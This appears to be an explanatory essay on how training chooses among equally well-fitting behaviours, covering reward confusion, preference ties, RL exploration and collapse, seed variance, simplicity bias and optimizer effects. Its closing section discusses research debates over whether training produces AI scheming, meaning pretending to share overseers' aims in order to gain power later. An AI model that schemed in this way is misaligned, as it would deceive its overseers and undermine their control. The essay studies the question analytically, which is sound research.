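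The feeding task shows how two reward functions can fit most of the training data equally well. Let x be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth in centimeters, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The correct reward is −|x|, which falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where −|x| and −x are identical, so both rank a spoon at 2 cm above one at 5 cm. When the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, −|x| is −10 but −x is +10. The reward model learned something close to −x, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. People would have rated this worse than feeding, but the data contained too few such cases to correct the model.

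Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the confusion involved the spoon's position, which the model needed. High test accuracy did not guarantee a good policy, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also simulated a rater who skipped any pair in which both attempts were poor. Test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect rater, but the resulting policies were far worse. Comparisons between two failures can show which kind is worse, and an optimizer needs this information when it reaches behaviors outside the training data.

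*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to the coin game, where the reward was correct. A confused reward model instead assigns higher reward to the wrong goal, so a policy can fail even if it learns to maximize its reward.

### What an "equal" label changes

Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater chooses A. If developers record a tie as half a vote for each answer, its loss is

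−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d).

The loss is lowest when the gap d is 0, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. At a gap of 3 it is 1.549, so training pushes strongly to shrink the gap. At a gap of 0.22 it is 0.699, only 0.006 above the minimum, but that gap is enough to produce a nine-to-one split when beta is 0.1. Training on "equal" labels therefore removes large gaps effectively but does little to remove the small ones that optimization magnifies.

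If a rater who has to choose between two equally good behaviors flips a coin and picks A, the loss is −ln σ(d), which keeps falling as A's reward lead over B, d, grows. Training then widens the gap until other examples, or limits on the model, stop it. Repeated votes on the same pair would correct this only slowly. Ten coin flips split evenly about 25% of the time, and a 6–4 split gives a gap of ln(6/4), or 0.41. With 100 flips, the typical gap is still about 0.2.

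Discarding ties can inflate the value a reward model assigns to a feature. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in that one answer uses jargon. Raters prefer the jargon in 24 pairs and the plain version in 16, and call the other 60 equal. Without the ties, the best-fitting value of jargon is ln(24/16) = 0.41. If each tie counts as half a vote for each version, the totals are 54 to 46 and the value is ln(54/46) = 0.16. With beta at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the jargon-filled version by 58 if developers discarded the ties and by 5 if they kept them.

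A reward model cannot learn from "equal" labels about failures that raters did not see or features that never varied in the comparisons. In the feeding task, the rewards −x and −|x| would have fit such labels equally well if both approaches in every pair had come from the front.

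## How much depends on which behaviors the learner happens to try?

A reward model can score any behavior, but in training it scores only those the learner tries. Exploration can therefore determine which of several equally rated behaviors the learner adopts, whatever scores the reward model would have given them. The learner may never try one of them, or it may find one early and strengthen it before trying the others. It may also try them all and, by chance, stop producing some.

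### Behaviors that never come up

If a policy produces a behavior with probability p, the chance that the behavior never appears in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a learner draws 6,400 answers to one prompt. A behavior with probability 0.001 has about a 0.2% chance of never appearing, while one with probability 0.00001 has a 94% chance. Both behaviors may earn the same reward, but training will almost certainly reinforce the first and probably never reinforce the second. Many runs draw far fewer answers per prompt. With eight answers on each of ten visits to the prompt, even the behavior with probability 0.001 has a 92% chance of never appearing.

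A behavior can also lose probability when it doesn't appear in a batch. Lochab and colleagues point out that the scores of sampled correct outputs rise while an unsampled output's score stays the same, so the unsampled output becomes less likely. They slightly overstate the effect when they conclude that an output far less likely than 1/K, where K is the number of answers per batch, cannot recover. When most samples are wrong, training lowers their scores, which can briefly make all other outputs more likely. Training on other prompts can also make a rare method more likely, since all prompts train the same weights.

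### A head start

Suppose answers A and B are both correct, each has a probability of 1%, and every other answer is wrong. A batch of eight sampled answers contains a correct one about 15% of the time, and 93% of those batches contain exactly one. The first useful update will therefore almost always strengthen only A or only B. If it doubles that answer's probability, the learner is then twice as likely to sample it as the other correct answer.

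Lochab and colleagues compare this process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the final share of red is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, so in four urns out of five neither color ends up with more than 90% of the balls. The early draws matter most. After three reds in a row, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red is 80%. Plain-gradient training favors an early leader more strongly than the urn does, because it widens a lead even without luck.

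In their simulation with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues also tried an exactly even start. All five runs still concentrated on one output. The first output won three runs and the other two won one each. An output that started ahead, even modestly, had won every time, so in this setting chance decided the winner only when the outputs started even.

### Drift between equals

Chance can eliminate one of two equally rated answers even if the update rule favors neither. For example, a policy might sample ten correct answers per round, each either A or B, and then adopt the proportions it sampled. If seven of the ten are A, the policy produces A with 70% probability in the next round. The proportions stay the same on average, but once a round contains no A, the policy will never produce A again.

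The decimals of a well-known number can serve as random digits for working through a run by hand. When A's share is 50%, the digits 0 to 4 count as A and the rest as B. At 40%, 0 to 3 count as A, and so on.

| Source of digits | Number of A's in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of e | 5, 5, 6, 4, 2, 0 | Only B remains after 6 rounds |
| Decimals of π | 5, 4, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Only A remains after 28 rounds |

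The two learners had the same rewards, the same starting policy and the same update rule. In the second run, A fell to one sample in ten for four rounds, but the learner still ended up favoring it.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it removes gene variants from a population even when they don't affect survival. An answer's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share. If two answers start with equal shares and each round uses n samples, one takes over after about 2n × ln 2 rounds on average, which is 14 rounds for ten samples and 139 for a hundred. If the policy moves only a tenth of the way toward the sampled proportions each round, this takes roughly a hundred times as long. Drift may therefore be slow in ordinary training, which takes small steps.

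*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a model in which GRPO preserves the ratios between correct answers on average, but random variation from batch to batch makes the policy wander until it concentrates on a few. This differs from the result of Lochab and colleagues because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar in effect assume the natural gradient. Under the plain gradient, random variation only has to create a small lead, which the updates then enlarge.

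### Coverage

How long a learner must search for a good answer depends on how often the reference policy already gives it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x),

where π₀ is the reference policy, π* is the best policy under the KL penalty, and the maximum runs over all prompts x and answers y. Suppose one answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, the reference policy gives the good answer a probability of 0.00001, and beta is 0.05. The best policy gives that answer 99.98%, so C is about 100,000. This is also the number of answers a learner would expect to draw from the reference policy before seeing the good one.

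Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simple class of policies, in which training can change log probabilities only through a fixed set of features of each answer. In the worst case, an algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with C, up to limits set by beta and the number of features. In the proof, only one answer is good, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can try parameter settings blindly until one makes that answer likely, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the answer appears.

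The bound applies to samples, which take computation, but not to ratings, which take people's time. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many pairs of answers but requests ratings only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already learned about. The number of ratings it needs does not grow with C. A learner that requests ratings for everything it produces may need about as many ratings as samples.

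A learner can miss a good answer even when C is small. Suppose answers A and B are equally correct, but A has a probability of 0.5 and B has a probability of 0.00001. The best policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cannot exceed 2, so C is at most 2. Yet a learner can come very close to the best policy without ever producing B.

### One format out of several

Companies rarely disclose what data their language models were trained on, which makes it hard to trace a trained habit to its origin. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on public data, including three collections of solved mathematics problems with recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 present solutions as computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 presents them in ordinary language. The researchers then used reinforcement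 learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers, regardless of format.

With every mixture of data, the models came to favor one format and suppress the others, often within the first pass through the problems. A stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, left some answers in a second format and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The formats were not exactly tied, because the models solved more problems in some than in others. In most runs the most accurate format became dominant, even if it started out less common than another. One model with 150 million parameters started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but soon wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. A difference in accuracy can easily cause such a shift. With hypothetical accuracies of 40% for TinyGSM answers,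 10% for OpenMathInstruct1 answers and 0% for the rest, the average reward would be 0.17. Training would then make the TinyGSM format more common, because its reward is above average, and the OpenMathInstruct1 format less common.

But accuracy did not always determine which format a model settled on. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of formats and was again more accurate in the TinyGSM format, yet it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model. A larger model, with a billion parameters, settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. Some formats may improve faster than others once training begins, and chance in the early batches may also have affected the results.

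One detail of the study is much closer to a true tie. At first, a model trained only on TinyGSM used two kinds of quotation mark around the comment that opens each program. Both kinds work equally well, but the model settled on one during reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the model generates 64 answers to each problem and learns to imitate the correct ones, with duplicates removed. Each round of imitation started again from the original model. This shifted the mix of formats only mildly, though it also improved accuracy less than the main method did. The result fits the idea that an early lead for one format grows during training, because restarting prevents a lead from building up in the weights from round to round, and removing duplicates stops a common answer from counting many times.

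### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

If training can strengthen only what a model already produces, the trained model should solve few problems that the starting model could not solve with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

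The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. For example, if a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45% but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

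A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match that of its starting model. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts at each problem, so reduced randomness did not fully explain the loss.

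Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, however many methods it uses. A model that has lost nine of its ten ways to solve a problem still passes if the tenth works, so pass@k can miss most changes in how the model chooses among equally rated behaviors.

Two papers also describe training as a choice among abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterward. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned from examples to work both forward and backward, and at first picked between the two strategies at random. Reinforcement learning taught it which strategy suited which type of problem, and its accuracy became nearly perfect.

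Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that reinforcement learning can produce new behavior. They trained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning. Rewarded only for its final answer, it learned to solve new problems that the starting model rarely solved even with many more attempts. They then trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts it found short, valid solutions that its starting version rarely found in 1,024, and it applied the same shortcuts to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

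Such results are consistent with the rule that training cannot directly reinforce an unsampled answer, because training can reinforce the answer's parts. Suppose a solution takes eight steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes the solution with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007, and has only a 6.5% chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. But it solves problems that need just two of these steps in 9% of attempts, so it can practice on them. If practice raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes the eight-step solution 43% of the time and will almost certainly find it in 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly found that new strategies emerged only if pretraining had organized the simple skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress.

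Longer training helps too, although it need not produce new methods. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after it seemed to have leveled off. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, concludes that training mainly sharpens choices where the starting model already succeeds and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence. This conclusion fits the eight-step example. It also suggests that a rare method will stay rare when a common one already solves the training problems, because a policy that earns full reward has no failures to learn from.

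### Would perfect exploration prevent the collapse?

Better exploration cannot preserve variety if the objective favors a single output. GX-Chen and colleagues make this argument for language models, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) makes it for image generators when one output has the highest reward and beta approaches 0. The latter paper also attributes part of the loss of variety to sampling.

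The objection is convincing when a learned reward model supplies the scores. Suppose 1,000 jokes are equally good, the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.22, and beta is close to 0. A learner that tries 50 jokes will settle on the one with the highest score, which will be about 0.50 too high on average. A learner that tries all 1,000 will settle on the joke that the reward model overrates most, with a score about 0.71 too high on average. Exploration changes which joke a learner settles on, but both learners end up telling only one.

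Perfect exploration would not stop a learner that takes plain gradient steps from collapsing onto one correct answer if one starts out more likely than the others. The equations that Rad and colleagues solved contain no randomness from sampling and still lead to collapse, even though the objective doesn't require it when a program gives every correct answer exactly the same reward. Exploration matters most when the tied answers start out almost equally likely, or when one is so rare that the learner never sees it.

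Attempts to improve exploration have had mixed results. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, pass@k improved only slightly. Lochab and colleagues tried four strengths of a bonus that rewards a language model for randomness. Such a bonus rewards variety among wrong answers as much as among right ones. The best setting raised average pass@64 from 81.85% to 82.04%, and the worst lowered it to 80.31%.

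Changing the starting model looks more promising. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on several deliberately different correct solutions to each problem, and added random noise to part of the input so that different noise would lead to different solutions. These models kept producing varied answers during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, while models given ordinary fine-tuning lost that variety.

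## Why do equally accurate models behave differently on new inputs?

Exploration matters only when a learner produces its own training examples. In supervised learning, someone supplies all the examples in advance, but many models can still fit them equally well. In a simple case, a model multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly.

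Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to that weight's effect on the error. Because both inputs are 1, both weights always move by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. Starting from (0, 0), they end at (1, 1). Starting from (2, −1), they keep their difference of 3 and end at (2.5, −0.5). On the input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5. Testing on more inputs with two equal numbers would never reveal this disagreement. For example, both models predict 6 for (3, 3).

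Among all the weights that fit, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, 2 compared with 6.5 for the other model. Training selects it because of the method used and because the weights start at zero. The pseudoinverse applies the same kind of rule to a redundant robot arm, but in that case an engineer wrote the rule into the controller.

### Pipelines that return many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that, throughout applied machine learning, equally accurate models can behave differently on new inputs. They call a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on tests. Developers usually treat such models as interchangeable.

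"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" detects underspecification by training the same model many times, changing only the random seed. The copies are then run on stress tests, whose inputs differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. If the copies perform equally well on the ordinary test but differently on a stress test, the training pipeline does not determine how the model behaves on those inputs.

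Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. Models that classify skin conditions differed more on some skin types than they did overall.

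D'Amour and colleagues tested language models using BERT, which Google released in 2018. They pretrained it with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. These models were about equally accurate but differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. Part of the difference came from the pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared reward models.

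D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of training data that favor the wrong rule. If most pictures of cows show grass, a model that uses the grass may score higher than one that ignores it, in which case every accurate model will share that fault. When a pipeline is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models would work well on new inputs, but the developers can't tell which ones from the test score.

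### A hundred copies of BERT

Both problems appear in an earlier experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

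The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs that show whether a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This usually gives the right answer on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy in percent for cases where the shortcut fails, on which guessing would score 50%.

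| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary test) | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Sentences with a conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the order of the training examples and a few starting weights decided whether a copy failed every time or got two-thirds right. All 100 copies failed on passive sentences, so the cause must be something they shared, such as the training data, the pretrained weights or the network's inductive bias. Changing the seed reveals that several behaviors fit the training data equally well only if different runs learn different ones.

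Ordinary testing showed little sign of these differences. Two models that are each 84% accurate can disagree on up to 32% of the examples, but pairs of copies disagreed on only 6.9% of the MNLI examples, and all 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many low points that a network like BERT could equally well reach, so small accidents determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports part of this. They sorted the 100 copies by whether one could move from one copy's weights to another's without passing through a region of high loss. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the word-overlap cases, so the copies that used grammar were mostly in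 a different low-loss region from those that used the shortcut.

Some differences between seeds are only noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. The standard deviation on swapped subjects and objects in HANS was 17 points, which is far too large to be noise of this kind. HANS has 1,000 examples of each type, so copies that differed only by independent errors on single examples would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

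### Newer models

Repeating a full pretraining run is expensive, so most of the recent evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned six copies of a speech-recognition system built on a language model with two billion parameters. Each copy was trained with a different random seed on 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks. On new audiobook recordings, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error. In another dataset, the system was least accurate for Black speakers, and the gap between copies for that group was 4.68 points.

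All six copies started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them only through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and the order of the data. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation in the main fairness measure remained. The order of the data is therefore the most likely cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not rule out small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers.

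Training on 960 hours that included less clear recordings greatly reduced the effect of the seed. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the seed's effect, as had making three passes through the 460 hours. Similarly, in the two-weight example, an input with two unequal numbers helps, while more inputs like (1, 1) do not.

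Other work finds that language models can become more alike as training goes on. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the next-word predictions of models with different seeds. The predictions became similar early in training and then moved apart. They slowly converged again in larger models but never did in smaller ones. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which of several models had written a text. When the models differed only in starting weights or only in data order, telling them apart became harder as training went on, up to a trillion tokens.

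Grammatical performance also looks fairly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical test and training setup. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one percentage point of accuracy for models well above chance. In a tenth of the combinations, the gap was at least 0.160, or about eight points.

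These findings are compatible with the speech results. The models converged on ordinary text, which is the kind of data they trained on, just as the speech models converged on audiobooks. Models that behave alike can still work differently inside. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a small language model learned to interpret ambiguous words at about the same pace, but the parts of the network that mattered most for this were in different layers.

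Averaging results across random seeds can hide large differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models that learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers, and found that the seeds split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the average is 50%, which is far from every run's score. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the seed used in fine-tuning significantly changed language models' predictions on individual test items as well as their overall scores.

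### A preference for simple features

When every copy of a model chooses the same one of several equally accurate solutions, the usual explanation is that training favors simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with data in which two features each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while four are needed if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

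Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of network on images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could predict the label from either half. All four kinds reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the test images, so that they no longer matched the labels, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, the networks did no better than chance. Yet one of these networks was able to learn from the photographs, because it reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

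The digits were slightly more useful than the photographs, which could explain why the networks relied on them. Another experiment rules out this explanation for simpler data. In that experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still ignored the complex features and got about 5% of the test cases wrong. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and made no errors. Shah and colleagues got the same result with many different training settings. Combining the predictions of several independently trained networks did not help, because they all ignored the same features.

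They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are one simple feature, one feature with three bands, and many that are pure noise. After training, the weight on the simple feature is larger than the weight on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the factor is about 100, ignoring logarithmic terms.

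*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that no one has a general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers have demonstrated simplicity bias mainly on artificial or partly artificial data where the features are obvious. Researchers also measure simplicity in different ways. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work in which networks first learn functions that change slowly as the input changes, and other work in which they rely on surface statistics of images. The paper itself measures how difficult each group of examples is for the model being studied.

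These measures can rank rules differently. The rule "the whole-number part of x is even", for x between 0 and 100, takes only a few words to write down, but its answer alternates across 100 bands. The rule "x is above 37.2918" has a single boundary but takes more digits to state exactly. The form of the input matters too. Approximating a circular boundary around the origin takes many straight pieces if the inputs are horizontal and vertical position, but only one cutoff is needed if the input is distance from the origin.

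Simplicity therefore helps predict what a model will learn only if we choose how to measure it in advance. In the robot feeding task of Tien and colleagues, −x is a straight line and the correct reward, −|x|, has a bend, so Shah's method of counting straight pieces would have predicted that the model would learn −x, as it did. No one knows how to do this counting for two rules in a language model, such as "tell the truth" and "say what the evaluator believes".

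### Functions that fill more of parameter space

Many different settings of a network's weights, or parameters, can produce the same behavior. If some behaviors correspond to far more settings than others, training might find those behaviors more often for that reason alone. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed this explanation, which later papers call the volume hypothesis.

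In the two-weight model, training is exactly equivalent to a random draw from the solutions that fit the example. If someone draws both weights at random from a standard normal distribution and keeps only the draws that fit, the predictions for (1, 0) average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Gradient descent that starts from random weights with the same distribution changes their sum to 2 and leaves their difference alone, so its predictions have the same average and spread.

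Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether this is roughly true of real networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on a few examples at a time. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on two-class tasks, such as telling apart two groups of images, until each copy fit the training data perfectly. They treated two copies as the same function if they gave the same label to every test item, and counted how often each function appeared. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each function.

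The two frequencies agreed closely for several kinds of network and several optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights in response to its errors. The estimated probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both methods nearly always found simple, accurate functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a network's inductive bias comes mainly from its structure and less from the optimizer.

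No one can test this on a large network by drawing weights at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random starting weights would match the trained behavior of Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Such estimates can still be used to compare networks. They trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training data but badly on other images. The second had a smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts, although they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

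Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training samples all solutions in proportion to their volume, is probably false for real networks. Within a single valley, gradient descent moves fastest in the steepest directions, so it does not sample evenly. They consider it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given valley is roughly proportional to that valley's volume.

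Direct comparisons of training with random sampling give mixed results. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) found that making networks deeper harmed both trained and randomly sampled ones, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Making them wider clearly improved only the trained networks, which suggests that the improvement came from SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. Across three kinds of network and two datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training data grew. The optimizer had the larger influence when there were few examples, but volume began to matter as their number increased.

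Most of these studies compare behavior on test data that resemble the training data. Two functions that Mingard and colleagues counted as the same could still disagree about pixelated images or unfamiliar speakers. A close match between SGD and random sampling on ordinary test items is therefore little evidence of how they compare on inputs where such functions disagree.

### The effect of the optimizer

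The choice of optimizer can change which solution a model learns. Suppose the two-weight model is trained on the input (1, 3) instead of (1, 1), with the answer still 2 and both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent moves the second weight three times as fast as the first and ends at (0.2, 0.6). Adam, the most widely used family of optimizers for language models, rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. In a simplified version of Adam, both weights move equally fast and end at (0.5, 0.5). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but for the input (1, 0), the first predicts 0.2 and the second predicts 0.5.

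The units of measurement also matter. If the two inputs are lengths, (1, 3) could be the old input (1, 1) with the second length measured in feet instead of yards. The problem is the same, but gradient descent from zero now predicts 0.2 instead of 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a claim about an optimizer's bias is incomplete unless it specifies how the model represents its functions.

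Mathematicians have worked out which solutions gradient descent reaches in some simple models, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarizes several of these results. For example, when a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual losses approaches the line farthest from the nearest examples. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers mostly compare optimizers by speed and neglect the kind of solution each one finds. They would like designers to choose optimizers for the properties a model should have.

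*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports experiments on financial data, where much of the variation is unpredictable. Models trained with different optimizers learned different functions, but their test errors were statistically indistinguishable.

The slight influence that Mingard and colleagues found can be consistent with this. With the input (1, 3) and random starting weights, the average prediction for (1, 0) is 0.2 under gradient descent and 0.5 under the simplified Adam. But the standard deviation is about 1 for both, so the random starting weights affect the prediction in any single run more than the choice of optimizer does. The optimizer shifts every run in the same direction, but someone who trains only once could not tell its effect from chance.

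### Counting motives

Some AI researchers have tried to predict a future system's motives by counting the possible motives that could lead it to behave well in training. One of these is scheming, which means pretending to share its overseers' aims in order to gain power later. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

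Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming contains two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, training picks more or less evenly among all the goals that earn high reward, and most of them belong to schemers, because a schemer can want almost anything. In the hazy version, the premise is only that there are many ways to be a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relies more on the hazy version.

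Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argues that a bias toward simplicity might favor a deceptive model over one that has the intended goal. A model with the intended goal must represent that particular goal, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and can infer that behaving well in training serves that goal. Whether simplicity favors the deceptive model depends on how simplicity is measured, especially on how much the measure penalizes the extra reasoning that deception requires.

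Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same logic would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Suppose a network has fit its training data and must sort 100 new images into two classes. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, and fewer than 2 in 10¹⁷ of these get at least 90 images right. By the counting argument, the network should do about as well as a coin flip, but trained networks often get more than 90 right.

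Belrose and Pope also object to treating the options as equally likely, because the result depends on how one lists them. If the list is helpfulness, a liking for praise and a desire for power, each motive gets a probability of one-third. If someone splits the desire for power into ten motives according to what the power is for, its share rises to ten-twelfths, or 83%, although nothing about the system has changed. Finally, they doubt that an AI system has an inner goal separate from its behavior that one could count.

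The work on volume explains why counting fails for the images. Functions that fit the same data can differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so counting them is almost no help in predicting which kind training will produce. A thousand scheming motives that are each a million times less likely than helpfulness would together be only a thousandth as likely as helpfulness. To defend the counting argument, its supporters would have to estimate how likely training is to produce each kind of motive, and no one has a method for that.

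Several commenters agreed that the strict version is very weak, and one considered the hazy version weak evidence too. Another objected that networks avoid overfitting partly because people spent years finding methods to prevent it, and that no one has done the same to prevent scheming. This objection has some force. The networks that Mingard and colleagues studied favored simple functions even with random weights, but people had selected those designs partly because they generalize well.

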